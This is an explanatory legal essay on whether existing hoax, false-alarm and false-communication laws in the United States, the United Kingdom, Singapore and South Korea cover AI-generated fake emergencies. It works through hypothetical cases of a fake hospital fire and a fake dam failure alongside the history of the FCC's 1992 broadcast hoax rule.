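# Using existing hoax and false-alarm laws against harmful AI-generated falsehoods

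## What are hoax rules, and why apply them to AI-generated content?

A hoax rule is a law or regulation that punishes people who knowingly spread false information about a crime, attack, disaster or other emergency. Many countries have one, and a good number of these rules predate AI that can produce a convincing photograph from a written sentence. Hoax rules exist because false alarms make people run from nonexistent dangers and send police officers, fire crews and ambulances where nobody needs them.

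Suppose someone in a small town uses an image generator to make a picture of the local hospital on fire, when there is no fire, and posts it to the town's group chat with a warning to stay away. Dozens of members forward the picture, several call the emergency number, the fire service sends three engines, and ambulance dispatchers divert a patient with chest pain to a hospital further away. The picture is AI-generated content, meaning images, video, audio or text that a generative AI system has produced or substantially altered. A skilled prankster could have made a similar picture with photo-editing software ten years earlier, or just typed the lie, and the fire service would still have sent the engines. The damage comes from people believing there is a fire, and hoax rules already deal with that. This is the main reason to try applying them to AI-generated content before writing new rules.

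AI has made the deception easier. The OECD's *AI-Generated 'Homeless Man' Prank on TikTok Triggers Emergency Calls and Police Warnings* collects press reports that in October 2025 TikTok users with no special skill sent relatives AI images of a homeless man inside their house, and that frightened recipients in the United States and Britain called the police.

### Who could be liable

Several people and organisations played a part in the hospital scare. The maker of the picture is the easiest to blame because they know it is fake. But hoax rules mostly punish spreading, and the maker may not be the first person to post the picture. For example, one neighbour might make it to try out the software, and another might find it and post it as news.

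Under the UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023), someone who forwards another person's direct message or shares their post also counts as a sender and can commit the offence of sending a false communication. They must know that the message is false, though, and few people who share an alarming message in a frightened group chat know that.

These rules mostly do not apply to the platform, here the company that runs the chat service. Under the same section of the UK Act, a company does not "send" a message merely because the message travelled over its internet service. This fits the offence's origin in a project by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. The Commission's *Reform of the communications offences* limits that project to the criminal liability of individuals and leaves platforms to separate regulation.

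The AI developer, whose system generated the image of the flames, is a step further removed from the hoax. The Wyoming Legislature's bill *An Act relating to crimes and offenses* (2026) would stop defendants from using AI involvement as a defence to a crime and would give AI developers some immunity. By contrast, a separate provision of the *Online Safety Act 2023* treats whoever offers a content-generating tool on a service as having control over what the tool generates. But that provision concerns the duties of online services and does not affect the offence of sending false messages.

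Finally, an agency may act on the picture. A fire service that sends engines is a victim of the hoax, but if it repeats the claim in a public warning, it is also spreading it. Officials can easily end up in this position. In August 2026, Singapore's authorities searched a reservoir and suspended water activities there because of an AI image of a crocodile, as the Chinese news site 央广网 reported in *“水库鳄鱼”AI图引恐慌 一男子在新加坡受指控* (2026). A rule against knowing falsehood does not apply to an agency that acts in good faith.

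### Four families of rule

Some rules bind only broadcasters. The most relevant is the broadcast hoax rule, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of radio and television, adopted in 1992. *Broadcast hoaxes* (2024), in the Code of Federal Regulations, prohibits a station from airing information it knows to be false about a crime or catastrophe if doing so foreseeably and directly causes substantial public harm. A member of a group chat holds no broadcasting licence, so the rule would not apply to the hospital picture unless a station aired it.

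The definitions in the FCC's hoax rule are useful beyond broadcasting. Public harm means damage to property or to public health or safety, or the diversion of police and other safety authorities from their duties. The FCC also requires that the harm begin immediately and that any damage be direct and actual. Harm is foreseeable if the person responsible could have expected it, though laws differ on how certain that expectation must be. The FCC's standard is high, requiring "a significant degree of certainty".

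Alert signal rules protect the sounds that announce an official warning. In the United States, these are the coded tones and two-tone attention signal of the Emergency Alert System for radio and television, and the signal that precedes emergency messages on mobile phones. Nobody may transmit these sounds, or a recording or imitation of them, except in a real emergency, an authorised test or an approved public service announcement. The FCC's *False, Fraudulent, or Unauthorized Use of the Emergency Alert System* (2019) treats a sound as an imitation if an average listener could reasonably mistake it for the real signal, which excludes ordinary sirens, bells and klaxons. A television channel would therefore break the rule if it showed an AI-made video of the burning hospital with a convincing copy of the attention signal on the soundtrack, but not if the soundtrack had only fire engine sirens.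 Broadcasters and other companies that carry alerts must also tell the FCC within 24 hours of discovering that they have sent a false alert. The version of the regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile only encourages government agencies to report false alerts.

False-reporting laws apply to everyone. They cover hoax calls to the police, including swatting, which means falsely reporting a violent emergency so that armed officers go to a chosen address. Some also cover false warnings to the public. New York's offence, as set out in a bill on the New York State Senate's website, applies to anyone who "circulates" a false warning of a crime, catastrophe or emergency, knowing it to be false or baseless. The federal statute, printed in the U.S. Code's *False information and hoaxes* (2010), is narrower, covering only believable false information about certain federal offences, including terrorism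 and crimes involving explosives or biological weapons. It could cover the hospital picture if the caption blamed a bomb, but not if it blamed faulty wiring.

General offences of harmful false communication do not require an emergency. The UK's Online Safety Act, in the part headed *Communications offences*, makes it a crime to send a message that one knows to be false, without reasonable excuse, intending to cause "non-trivial psychological or physical harm" to people likely to encounter it. A prankster who wanted a laugh and gave no thought to frightened families might lack that intention, but could still be liable under a law that requires only foreseeable harm. Much of the difficulty with AI hoaxes concerns this mental state, the legal term for what the accused must have known, intended or disregarded.

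### Rules about harm and rules about technology

A harm-based rule makes liability depend on harm that somebody caused, intended or could have foreseen. The Law Commission's *Modernising Communications Offences* (2021) makes the clearest argument for writing criminal law this way. It proposed replacing older British offences defined by categories of content such as "grossly offensive" or "indecent". In the Commission's view, those categories covered some harmless messages and missed some harmful ones. Sexual messages between consenting adults might be indecent without hurting anyone, and prosecutors had used the old law against a man who joked on Twitter about blowing up an airport. A message could also do serious damage because of who received it, even if its content didn't fit any of the categories.

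Harm-based rules differ over whether the harm must actually happen. The FCC's broadcast hoax rule requires it. The Law Commission rejected that requirement for its own general offence, reasoning that a person is guilty because they sent a message likely to cause harm, and that the result does not affect how blameworthy they are. If a dispatcher sees through a hospital hoax, the sender is as culpable under the Commission's approach as if the hoax had sent out every crew at the fire station, but has not violated the FCC's rule.

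A technology-neutral rule is one whose wording does not depend on how the content was made. The Law Commission used a similar phrase to mean neutrality between channels of communication. It wanted one offence to cover letters, social media posts and files sent from phone to phone, partly so that the law would stay useful as technology changed and partly so that the same lie would not be criminal in one medium and lawful in another. The older statute applied only to messages on a "public electronic communications network", a poor fit for Bluetooth or Apple's AirDrop. The broadcast hoax rule is neutral only in the first sense, because it applies equally to an AI-generated video and an actor reading a script but binds only holders of broadcasting licences. For hoaxes that spread through group chats, the limit on channels is the bigger obstacle.

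AI-specific rules apply because AI generated or altered the content. A duty to label such content is a typical example. Vermont's *An act relating to the use of synthetic media in elections* (2025), tracked by BillTrack50, requires disclosure when someone publishes deceptive synthetic media within 90 days before an election. Its definition of synthetic media covers other digital manipulation as well as AI, so the line between AI-specific rules and other rules is slightly unclear in practice.

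Many technology-neutral rules are not harm-based. The alert signal rule applies to a tone from any source, and the FCC notes that it need not show harm to prove a violation. It penalised the media companies Viacom and ESPN over a film trailer that contained the tones. A harm-based rule can also be limited to particular technologies. One New York bill, summarised by BillTrack50, would make it a felony to create and distribute a highly realistic fabricated recording of an identifiable person, without consent and with intent to harm that person's wellbeing. The bill is aimed at fabrications made with AI and similar technologies, so it would not cover a lie in plain text, however much harm the writer intended. Maryland enacted a measure in 2026 that also refers to both harm and specific technology. billtracker.site's *Criminal Law* (2026) summarises it as covering conduct meant to cause physical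 injury, serious emotional distress or economic damage, with prohibitions on certain uses of AI and deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made depictions of things that never happened.

Legislators sometimes add AI to a neutral rule without obviously changing what it covers. A bill on the New York State Senate's website would insert the words "including using artificial intelligence" into the state's false-reporting offence. The offence already covers anyone who knowingly starts or circulates a false warning by any means, so the new words appear to describe conduct that is already criminal. They might still be useful in making that clear to police and pranksters.

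### Hoaxes and other falsehoods

If the poster in the hospital example had seen steam from the laundry and honestly mistaken it for smoke, hoax rules would not apply, even though the consequences could be identical. The Law Commission deliberately left out messages that the sender believes, "no matter how dangerous those communications may be". Most people who forward a convincing fake believe it, so hoax rules would not cover them either.

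Satire and fiction are deliberately false but not meant to be believed. When the FCC proposed its rule in 1991, it noted that dramatisations are "false" by definition and asked for comment on how to protect them. It said the rule was aimed at a narrow group of cases that could cause substantial public harm, not at pranks that merely upset people, such as one that had distressed some football fans. Under the final rule, harm is presumed not to have been foreseeable if the broadcaster clearly and reasonably labelled the programme as fiction. Such a label is less reliable in a group chat, where anyone who forwards a picture can leave it off.

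Fraud uses a falsehood to take money or property. The California State Senate's *Becker bill aims to curb fraud involving AI deepfakes* describes a woman who lost her home and life savings to scammers who used deepfake technology to impersonate an actor. The scam triggered no emergency response, and it was recognizably wrong without a hoax rule. Defamation concerns damage to someone's reputation. Both can overlap with a hoax. For example, the person who posted the hospital picture might also ask for donations to the victims, or name a nurse as the arsonist.

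Political falsehood is a broader and more contested subject, and lawmakers have mostly treated it separately. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States* counts 28 states that had enacted laws on deepfakes in political communications by January 9, 2026. American broadcasting law makes a similar distinction. The FCC's *Broadcasting False Information* covers hoaxes and deliberate news distortion under separate headings, and *What News Distortion Means in Broadcast Law* (2026) says the agency has been more willing to act against false reports of catastrophes than on complaints about slanted war reporting.

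Much other false AI content also involves no invented emergency. In May 2026, US federal prosecutors charged two men over AI-made nude images of female celebrities under a new law written for sexual deepfakes, as Offenhartz (2026) reported in *They created AI nudes that got millions of views online*. In August, people shared AI-generated portraits that supposedly showed two police officers killed in a crash near Middlesbrough, in the north of England. The crash was real but the faces were invented, according to Full Fact's *Fake portraits of police officers killed in crash shared online* (2026). Such pictures might deeply hurt a family, but they contain no false report of danger for the emergency services to respond to.

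Hoax rules therefore cover only the small part of false AI content in which somebody knowingly invents an emergency. Do the existing rules deal with that part well enough, and what would AI-specific rules add?

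## What must be proved under the US broadcast hoax rule?

To punish a station under the broadcast hoax rule, the FCC must prove four things: that the station aired false information about a crime or catastrophe, that the company holding its licence knew the information was false, that substantial public harm was foreseeable, and that the broadcast directly caused such harm. The FCC set this demanding test in 1992 after struggling to punish several radio hoaxes, and over the objections of broadcasters who wanted no rule.

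### How the rule came about

Orson Welles's 1938 radio drama *War of the Worlds* told the story of a Martian invasion partly through fake news bulletins. According to Levine's *A History and Analysis of the Federal Communications Commission's Response to Radio Broadcast Hoaxes* (2000), the FCC has struggled ever since to prevent harmful hoaxes without discouraging imaginative radio. In 1985 the FCC dropped its policy on "scare announcements", calling it "regulatory overkill". When it proposed the hoax rule in *Amendment of Part 73 of the Commission's Rules Regarding Broadcast Hoaxes* (1991), it recalled that one stunt it had discussed in 1985 was an excited announcement that amoebas were invading a city. Stations still had a general duty to serve the public interest after the policy ended, and the FCC warned that a new *War of the Worlds*, aired without any announcement that it was fiction,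 might breach that duty.

More serious hoaxes followed within a few years. KSLX falsely reported that somebody had taken the station hostage, and WCCC reported a volcanic eruption nearby. WALE, in Providence, Rhode Island, announced that someone had shot one of its hosts in the head, and police rushed to the scene. In *With April Fools Day Almost Upon Us, Broadcasters Beware of the FCC Hoax Rule*, the broadcasting lawyer Oxenford (2026) writes that the incidents that led to the rule included a hostage hoax and bulletins claiming that a local rubbish dump had "exploded like a volcano". Emergency teams responded to both after listeners called.

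The hoax at KROQ, in Pasadena, California, wasted the most police time. On 13 June 1990 its morning hosts invited listeners to confess their crimes on air, and an anonymous caller said he had murdered his girlfriend. The caller was a friend of the hosts who worked at a radio station in Arizona. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department spent ten months on a homicide investigation. The TV programme *Unsolved Mysteries* replayed the confession twice and received about 400 responses linking it to real crimes. The hosts hid the truth from their managers until April 1991, when law enforcement officials passed on incriminating information. The licensee then suspended both hosts without pay, apologised on air and arranged for them to repay the sheriff's department. The FCC still admonished the licensee in its letter to the station, *Inquiry into Broadcast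 of Hoax Murder Confession over Station KROQ-FM, Pasadena California* (1991), which describes the hosts' deception and the company's response.

On 29 January 1991, during the Persian Gulf War, a disc jockey at KSHE in St Louis announced that the United States was under nuclear attack. A tone like the one used for official emergency broadcasts played in the background. The FCC fined the station $25,000 and said the stunt could have caused widespread panic, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991).

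Of these five stations, only KSHE paid a fine, and the FCC could impose it only because the Communications Act separately prohibits false distress signals. The KROQ hoax included no such signal, so the FCC could either send a letter of admonition, which might count against the station when its licence came up for renewal, or take the licence away. In an earlier case, it had refused to renew a station's licence partly because the station had staged the kidnapping of its own disc jockey. That station had refused a police request to call off the hoax, and had broadcast a rebuttal when a local television station exposed the hoax. The FCC wanted a penalty for hoaxes that deserved more than a letter but less than the loss of a licence.

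### The broadcasters' objections

All five organisations that filed formal comments opposed the proposal: the networks CBS, NBC and National Public Radio, the National Association of Broadcasters, and the law firm Haley, Bader & Potts. They argued that harmful hoaxes were rare and that stations already had good reasons to avoid them. They said an admonition could endanger a licence, hoaxers might face criminal charges or lawsuits, and a station that tricked its audience would lose listeners.

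The FCC answered them in the order that adopted the rule, *Amendment of Part 73 Regarding Broadcast Hoaxes* (1992). It said it needed the rule because serious hoaxes threatened public safety even if they were infrequent, and that fines would deter stations better than letters. At the time it could fine a broadcaster up to $25,000 per violation, or $25,000 per day for a continuing violation, up to a total of $250,000. Haley had suggested a policy statement instead, arguing that a rule based on harm and foreseeability would force stations to make complicated judgements about programmes before airing them. The FCC replied that it could not fine anyone under a policy statement. It had borrowed harm and foreseeability from tort law, the law of civil wrongs, to keep the rule fair and narrow.

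The broadcasters also feared that vague definitions would discourage legitimate drama. CBS and National Public Radio were more willing to accept a rule confined to false reports of crimes and catastrophes, and the FCC adopted that limit. The FCC argued that this rule met the strict constitutional test for restrictions on speech, which requires the government to have a compelling reason and use the least restrictive means. It also cited a California case in which a radio contest led listeners to drive recklessly and a motorist died. The state's supreme court upheld a jury verdict against the station. That case concerned negligence and involved no false report, so it supports only the broader point that a broadcaster can be liable for physical harm it should have foreseen. The Supreme Court has since said more about when the Constitution protects false speech.

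### False information about a crime or catastrophe

Suppose the presenters of a local television station's breakfast show make an AI-generated clip of a dam failing as a prank, then air it as live footage. The dam is real, and several thousand people live in the valley below it. Families in the valley drive away, police officers close two bridges, and fire crews go from door to door.

The clip is clearly false information about a catastrophe, which the Code of Federal Regulations defines as a "disaster or imminent disaster involving violent or sudden event affecting the public". Because the definition includes imminent disasters, it would still apply if the presenters showed only cracks in the concrete and said that the dam was about to fail. The rule also covers false information about a crime, meaning any act or omission for which the law provides criminal punishment, so a fake clip of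 a saboteur planting explosives at the dam would qualify too. A false report that the reservoir had been slowly silting up for thirty years would probably not qualify, because it describes neither a crime nor anything violent or sudden.

The FCC's original proposal had no such limit. Its model rule covered any "information or other material" that the licensee knew to be false, provided the other conditions were met. The narrower wording the FCC adopted matters now because its current chair, Brendan Carr, has applied the word "hoaxes" to quite different broadcasts. In March 2026, Carr threatened the licences of broadcasters "running hoaxes and news distortions" while sharing a complaint by President Trump about war coverage, according to Bloomberg Government's *FCC's Carr Threatens Broadcast Licenses Over News Coverage* (2026). In October, during the midterm election campaign, he advised stations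 that airing some opinion polls could amount to a broadcast hoax, according to TALKERS's *FCC Chair Carr Threatens Media Over "Fake Polls"* (2026). His advice came just after one polling company turned out to have fabricated its data.

A group of legal scholars and free-speech organisations replied in TechFreedom's letter *"Fake Polls," News Distortion, Broadcast Hoaxes and the First Amendment* (2026) that even a station that knowingly aired a falsified poll would not break the hoax rule, because a poll is neither a crime nor a disaster. They are right about the rule's wording. Oxenford, who advises broadcasters, also thinks some of Carr's warnings concerned programmes that the rule has not traditionally been read to cover. The FCC's separate policy against deliberate news distortion is not limited to particular subjects, but mentioning the two together does not widen the hoax rule. An AI-generated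 video of a candidate giving a speech that never happened would also normally fall outside the hoax rule, however many voters it misled, because a speech is neither a crime nor a disaster.

### Knowledge that the information was false

The breakfast presenters knew that the dam was intact. Even if their managers knew nothing about the prank, the company is not protected, because the FCC holds a licensee accountable for what its employees do. The FCC reasoned that this would lead licensees to warn their staff about hoaxes and supervise them. CBS pointed out that in at least two of the recent cases the licensee did not know about the hoax, and had disciplined the staff and apologised. The FCC answered that making amends does not undo a violation, though it can reduce the penalty, sometimes to nothing.

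In the KROQ letter, the FCC held the company responsible even though it accepted that neither the managers nor the licensee had reason to suspect a hoax, that the hosts had thought of it on the spur of the moment, and that the company had not neglected its duty to supervise them. The decision predated the hoax rule and rested on the general public-interest duty, but the 1992 order carried the same principle into the rule.

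Suppose instead that a viewer made the dam clip and emailed it to the newsroom, and the editor believed it and aired it. The same families flee and bridges close, but the station has not violated the rule because nobody there knew the clip was false. Carelessness alone is not a violation, so an editor who aired the clip without calling the dam's operator is in the same position as one who spent an hour trying to check it. An editor with strong suspicions is a harder case, because neither the rule nor the 1992 order addresses whether deliberately avoiding the truth counts as knowing that the clip is false.

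FCC staff read the knowledge requirement strictly in *Free Press Emergency Petition for Inquiry Into Broadcast of False Information* (2020). The advocacy group Free Press had asked for an investigation of stations that aired President Trump's statements about COVID-19. The staff refused, saying that reporters were covering a fast-moving crisis, that much of the information was medical or technical and hard to confirm or refute in real time, and that it was "implausible, if not absurd" to suggest that stations had knowingly deceived the public. A newsroom with thirty seconds of footage of a collapsing dam would have similar difficulty verifying it, and less time to do so.

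If the dam's operator called later that morning to say that the dam was sound, and the editor accepted this but ran the clip again, the station would be knowingly broadcasting false information. Who made the clip would also matter. If one of the station's own video editors had slipped it into the news as a joke, the licensee would probably be liable even though everyone else at the station had believed it. If a stranger had made it and the station aired it by honest mistake, the rule would give the public no remedy against the station.

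### Foreseeable harm

The licensee must have been able to expect the harm with a "significant degree of certainty", so a remote chance that somebody might panic is not enough. The FCC tightened this part of the test while drafting. The 1991 model rule required only that the broadcast "could cause" substantial public harm, while the final rule requires it to be foreseeable that the broadcast "will cause" such harm.

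The test is what the licensee could have expected, so what the presenters actually had in mind matters less. A presenter who never considered that people might evacuate would have no defence if anyone who thought about it would have expected them to. An FCC guide for consumers says that the licensee must know "beforehand" that the broadcast will cause harm, but the rule does not require such knowledge, which would be much harder to prove.

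The FCC called the nature of the broadcast the "single greatest determinant" of foreseeability. The harder a story is to believe, the more confident a station can be that nobody will act on it. The FCC's proposal gave a giant gorilla climbing the Empire State Building as an example of content that might count in a station's favour. A station would be safe airing even a superbly animated clip of the same gorilla tearing down the dam, but not a realistic clip of water breaking through a dam that viewers know by name.

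The 1991 model rule listed April Fool's Day and Halloween as circumstances that might show that harm was not foreseeable. In its final order, the FCC kept timing as a possible factor but said that a very realistic hoax would not be excused just because it aired on 1 April. The number of complaints about a broadcast may also be relevant.

Broadcasters may presume that the public will behave rationally, and the FCC does not hold them responsible for unreasonable or unpredictable conduct. Leaving a valley when a dam seems to have burst is rational, so this presumption would not help the breakfast show. It might help if a viewer reacted to the clip by breaking into the dam's control room to open the gates, since the station could argue that it had no reason to expect that. The presumption is a legal standard, and how people actually respond to false warnings is a question for research.

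In the case decided in 2020, Free Press blamed the broadcasts for the poisoning of an Arizona couple who had swallowed fish tank cleaner after hearing about a possible drug treatment for COVID-19. The husband died. The FCC staff doubted that the broadcasts had influenced the couple, but said that even if they had, the harm was not foreseeable. The President had been talking about drugs that medical professionals might give to patients, and a station could not reasonably have expected listeners to swallow a cleaning product.

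If the station airs the same dam clip in an hour-long drama about a flood, with a clear and reasonable disclaimer that the programme is fiction, the harm is presumed not to have been foreseeable. As an example of what is reasonable, the FCC suggested disclaimers at the beginning, at the end and at least every 15 minutes in between, so a viewer who tuned in midway would soon learn that the flood was fictional. The FCC expected this presumption to "effectively remove" labelled fiction from liability, and did not say what evidence, if any, could overcome it.

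The FCC said that a fictional programme needs a disclaimer only if it would otherwise meet every part of the test, so a station can show a film without one if nobody could mistake it for a news report. In the 1991 proposal, the only protection was that a disclaimer would not count against the station. The FCC had worried that a disclaimer might look like proof that the station expected trouble, which would discourage stations from giving one.

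A caption reading "AI-generated" might not be enough to earn the presumption, because the disclaimer must describe the programme as fiction, and a news programme could use an AI-generated picture to illustrate a real flood. Viewers who saw the caption under the dam clip might reasonably conclude that the station had no camera at the scene and that they should still leave. "This is a drama, and the dam is safe" would be a much better label because it would tell viewers whether they are in danger.

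### Substantial harm that the broadcast directly caused

The harm can be damage or a diversion of the emergency services, and it must begin during the broadcast or shortly afterwards. It must also actually happen, since the FCC said that "the mere threat of harm is not sufficient".

Several broadcasters asked how much harm would be "substantial". The FCC declined to set a figure and left the matter to the facts of each case. But it said a story about an imaginary danger would most likely meet the standard if it diverted local police and emergency resources, caused widespread public disorder or harmed people's health or safety. The closed bridges and door-to-door visits in the valley should therefore be enough, even if nobody was hurt.

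Suppose instead that most viewers noticed that the water flowed the wrong way, and only four people rang the police, who told them that the dam was fine. The FCC considered that a handful of enquiries like these, or some complaints to the broadcaster, would probably fall short of substantial public harm. The station has therefore probably not broken the rule, even though the presenters acted as they did in the original example, with the same knowledge and the same disregard for the people in the valley.

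Before adopting the rule, the FCC asked in 1991 whether a station should escape liability because a "grossly irresponsible broadcast" happened to do less damage than it might have done, and whether a rule that required actual harm would deter anybody. It chose to require actual harm as one of several limits meant to protect speech. This makes the rule easier to defend against broadcasters who feared punishment for speculative dangers, but it also makes liability depend partly on luck. The FCC reportedly justified its fine against KSHE by the panic the station's mock nuclear attack could have caused. Under the hoax rule, it would have had to prove that the broadcast did cause substantial harm.

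The KROQ confession would have been easier to prove as a violation because it took up homicide detectives' time for months. It also upset people. The Los Angeles Times described the strong feelings of a woman who learned that the confession was fake, and whose 19-year-old daughter had been shot dead the year before. Distress like hers would probably not qualify by itself, since the rule is not aimed at broadcasts that merely upset people.

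The requirement that the broadcast cause the harm "directly" could be difficult to apply today. If viewers of the breakfast show ring the police or leave home, the connection is clear. If few people were watching, but one of them posted a clip online and people who saw it evacuated an hour later, the station could argue that the post caused the evacuation. The 1992 order does not deal with this situation.

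A station that does not violate the hoax rule may still face FCC action. When the FCC adopted the rule, it kept its older policies in force and said false programming could breach a licensee's public-interest duty even without meeting the rule's strict requirements. The station whose prank failed could therefore receive a letter of admonition, as KROQ did. If the station had used a convincing copy of the official attention signal, the alert signal rule would apply whether or not anyone was harmed.

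### Any technology, but only broadcasters

Nothing in the test depends on AI. The FCC would have had to prove the same things if the presenters had filmed a model dam, used old footage of a flood in another country or described the disaster aloud. The five hoaxes that led to the rule were made with microphones and, at most, a sound effect.

A realistic AI-generated clip makes it harder for a station to claim that nobody would believe the story, which strengthens the case that harm was foreseeable. But such clips also make it easier for an outsider to fool the newsroom, and a station that has been fooled lacks the knowledge that the rule requires. The rule is therefore well suited to a station that makes its own AI hoax but useless against one that carelessly repeats somebody else's.

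The rule's larger limitation is that it binds only the "licensee or permittee of any broadcast station" (a permittee is a company with permission to build a station). FCC staff noted in 2020 that the rule "does not extend to individuals or cable news networks". This is because American broadcasting law rests on a bargain in which a broadcaster gets free and exclusive use of a scarce radio frequency, and in return must serve the public interest of its local community. The FCC (2026) restated this bargain in a notice of 28 May that listed the ban on hoaxes among broadcasters' current duties. It contrasted broadcasters with distributors that use the internet or cable channels, which have no such obligation to a local community.

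The broadcast hoax rule would not apply to a valley resident who posted the dam clip on social media, even if the post caused everyone living below the dam to evacuate. Nor would it apply to a cable news network or an online streaming channel that knowingly showed the clip. At the television station, the rule makes the company liable, not the presenters who made the clip. Any case against the presenters or the resident would have to rest on other laws.

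## Which laws cover false emergencies spread by people who are not broadcasters?

Knowingly inventing an emergency can be a crime in the United States, the United Kingdom, Singapore, South Korea and China, even for people who are not broadcasters, but the offences differ greatly. In Singapore, the valley resident in the dam example would commit an offence just by posting the clip knowing it was fake. In South Korea, prosecutors would also have to prove that the clip misled officials and disrupted their work. Under the main US federal statute, the resident would probably not be guilty unless the clip suggested that somebody had blown up the dam.

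### United States

Section 1038 of the federal criminal code punishes "any conduct" meant to convey false or misleading information about certain serious crimes, if people might reasonably believe it. TRAC, a research centre that publishes federal enforcement data, reproduces the list of crimes, which consists of eight chapters of the code, on attacks against aircraft and vehicles, biological weapons, chemical weapons, explosives, firearms, shipping and terrorism, plus sabotage of nuclear sites, damage to pipelines and several crimes aboard aircraft.

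Because the list includes firearms offences, the statute can cover a false report of a gunman at a school. It applies even if the sender didn't want to hurt anyone and nobody responded to the hoax. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, rising to 20 if the hoax leads to serious injury and to life if it leads to a death, according to *18 U.S. Code § 1038*, a guide by the law firm The Federal Criminal Attorneys.

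The same section makes it a separate offence to falsely report the death, injury, capture or disappearance of a US service member during a war, as PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1038* explains. An AI-generated picture of a captured pilot could bring the same penalties as a fake bomb, even though it shows no danger to the people who see it.

The hoaxer may also have to pay for the response. Under the civil clause, which FindLaw reproduces, anyone who spends money on an emergency or investigative response can sue the hoaxer, even without a conviction. After a conviction, the court must order the defendant to reimburse state and local governments and non-profit fire and rescue services. But the civil clause covers only hoaxes about the crimes listed in the criminal offence, so a town that evacuated because of a false report of a natural flood could not use it.

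An older federal statute covers false reports of attempts to destroy or disable aircraft, motor vehicles and related facilities. It makes malicious reports a felony but imposes only a civil penalty for non-malicious ones, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's archived manual entry *Imparting Or Conveying False Information (Bomb Hoax)*. A passenger who thoughtlessly jokes about a bomb can therefore have to pay a penalty without going to prison.

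The Texas offence of false alarm or report is much broader. The University of Texas at Austin's *False Alarm or Report* quotes the law as applying to anyone who "knowingly initiates, communicates or circulates" a report of a bombing, fire, offence "or other emergency" that they know is false or baseless. The report must also be one that "would ordinarily" cause an emergency agency to act, put someone in fear of imminent serious injury, or stop people using a building, public place or vehicle. The resident's dam clip meets this test whatever the caption says about the cause. So does a neighbour's repost, if the neighbour knows the clip is fake.

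The usual maximum penalty for a false alarm or report in Texas is a year in jail and a $4,000 fine, according to the law firm Versus Texas. According to FindLaw's *False Alarm or Report* (2024), the offence becomes a state jail felony, with a maximum of two years, if the false emergency involves a school, a university or a public service such as the water or power supply. A dam that supplies drinking water might qualify. Public.Law's *Tex. Penal Code Section 42.06* lists no amendment after 2013, so the wording was in place well before ordinary people could generate realistic video.

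In 2021 Texas made swatting a separate offence. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1056* applies only to false reports that reach the police, the 911 service or another official recipient, including reports the offender causes someone else to make. According to FindLaw's *False Report to Induce Emergency Response* (2024), the offence is a third-degree felony, punishable by up to ten years in prison, if someone is seriously injured or killed as a direct result of the responders' lawful conduct.

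The main Massachusetts offence covers false reports to the 911 system, but not false warnings to the public as such. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14B* applies to anyone who wilfully and maliciously gives a 911 centre information that they know or have "reason to know" is false, or causes such a communication. It applies only if emergency services then set out for a nonexistent emergency or the wrong place. Someone who posts the dam clip hoping that neighbours will ring 911 might be guilty if crews respond. Because prosecutors must prove malice, a person who posts it to collect likes would have a better defence.

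A first offence in Massachusetts carries up to two and a half years in jail or a $1,000 fine, and a repeat offence up to ten years in prison. The court must also order the defendant to repay what the hoax cost the emergency services, although it can reduce or waive the sum for substantial financial hardship. A bill in the 2025–26 session proposes stricter penalties, according to LegiPlex's *An Act relative to false reporting of emergencies*. Massachusetts separately punishes false reports of crimes to police officers, with up to a year in jail under the 2015 text reproduced in Justia's *Section 13A False reports to police officers* (2015). That offence does not require a dispatch, but it would not cover a false report that a dam had failed in a storm, because such a failure is not a crime.

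### United Kingdom

Section 179 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* covers false information on any subject. The sender must know that the message is false and intend it to cause non-trivial harm, but the harm need not happen. The intended harm must be to a "likely audience", meaning anyone who could foreseeably see the message, even after other people forward it.

Section 179 of the Online Safety Act 2023 requires an intention to harm the audience, and wasting police time does not clearly count as such harm. A resident who spread a false alarm to watch the fire engines, and assumed that everyone would be fine, may lack the necessary intention. An older offence in the Communications Act 2003 would have been easier to prove, because it required only a purpose of causing annoyance, inconvenience or needless anxiety. The 2023 Act repealed that offence for England and Wales and Northern Ireland,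 but it still applies in Scotland, where section 179 does not.

In England and Wales, the maximum sentence under section 179 is six months in prison, or 51 weeks for offences committed after a sentencing provision of 2003 takes effect. The section exempts recognised news publishers, licensed broadcasters, on-demand programme services and cinema films. Its scope is therefore nearly the opposite of the American broadcast hoax rule, which applies to broadcasters. If the breakfast show aired its dam clip in England or Wales, a viewer who reposted it to terrify people in the valley could commit this offence, but the station could not.

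The British bomb-hoax offence has a much heavier penalty, a maximum of seven years in prison since a 1991 amendment, and a much narrower subject. Section 51 of the *Criminal Law Act 1977* makes it a crime to communicate information that one knows or believes to be false, intending someone to believe that a bomb or "other thing liable to explode or ignite" is present somewhere. The hoaxer need not have a particular victim in mind, so a public post is enough. Prosecutors need not prove that anyone evacuated or that the hoaxer wanted to hurt or frighten anyone.

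### Singapore, South Korea and China

Singapore's offence has the fewest elements. Section 14D of the *Miscellaneous Offences (Public Order and Nuisance) Act 1906* applies to anyone who uses telecommunications to send a message, including an image or sound, that they know is false or fabricated. The section does not require an emergency, any harm or an intention to harm, so read literally, it covers even a trivial lie texted to a friend. The maximum penalty is three years in prison and a fine of S$10,000.

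In 2024 Singapore added a defence for senders who can prove that a false message had a legitimate purpose related to public order, public safety, national security or dealing with crime. The Act gives the example of a government agency that sends fake phishing emails to teach people about scams. The defence would not cover a message sent only as comedy. Police have also used the section for falsehoods that did not report a sudden emergency. The Singapore Police Force's *Man To Be Charged For Communicating False Information* (2020) announced a charge over a post about COVID-19 restrictions in a Facebook group called "Taxiuncle".

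Harm does matter under Singapore's separate law on online falsehoods. According to the text reproduced in LawPlayer's *Communication of false statements of fact in Singapore*, the sender must know or have reason to believe both that a statement is false and that communicating it is likely to damage a listed public interest, such as public health, safety or tranquillity.

South Korea can prosecute a hoax as obstruction of official duties under Article 137, although the article does not mention false alarms. It punishes anyone who interferes with a public official's duties "by fraudulent means" with up to five years in prison or a fine of up to 10 million won, according to the translation in CYRILLA's *Criminal Act*. The law firm Daeryun Law describes a case under this article against a client who had posted about a bomb at a state institution.

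Daeryun Law also summarises the test that the Supreme Court of Korea applied in 2016. The deception must lead the other party to act or decide mistakenly, and this must obstruct a specific duty that an official is actually performing. If police saw the dam clip, rang the operator and learned within two minutes that the dam was sound, the resident could argue that nobody had made a mistaken decision. That argument would be much weaker if the police closed both bridges.

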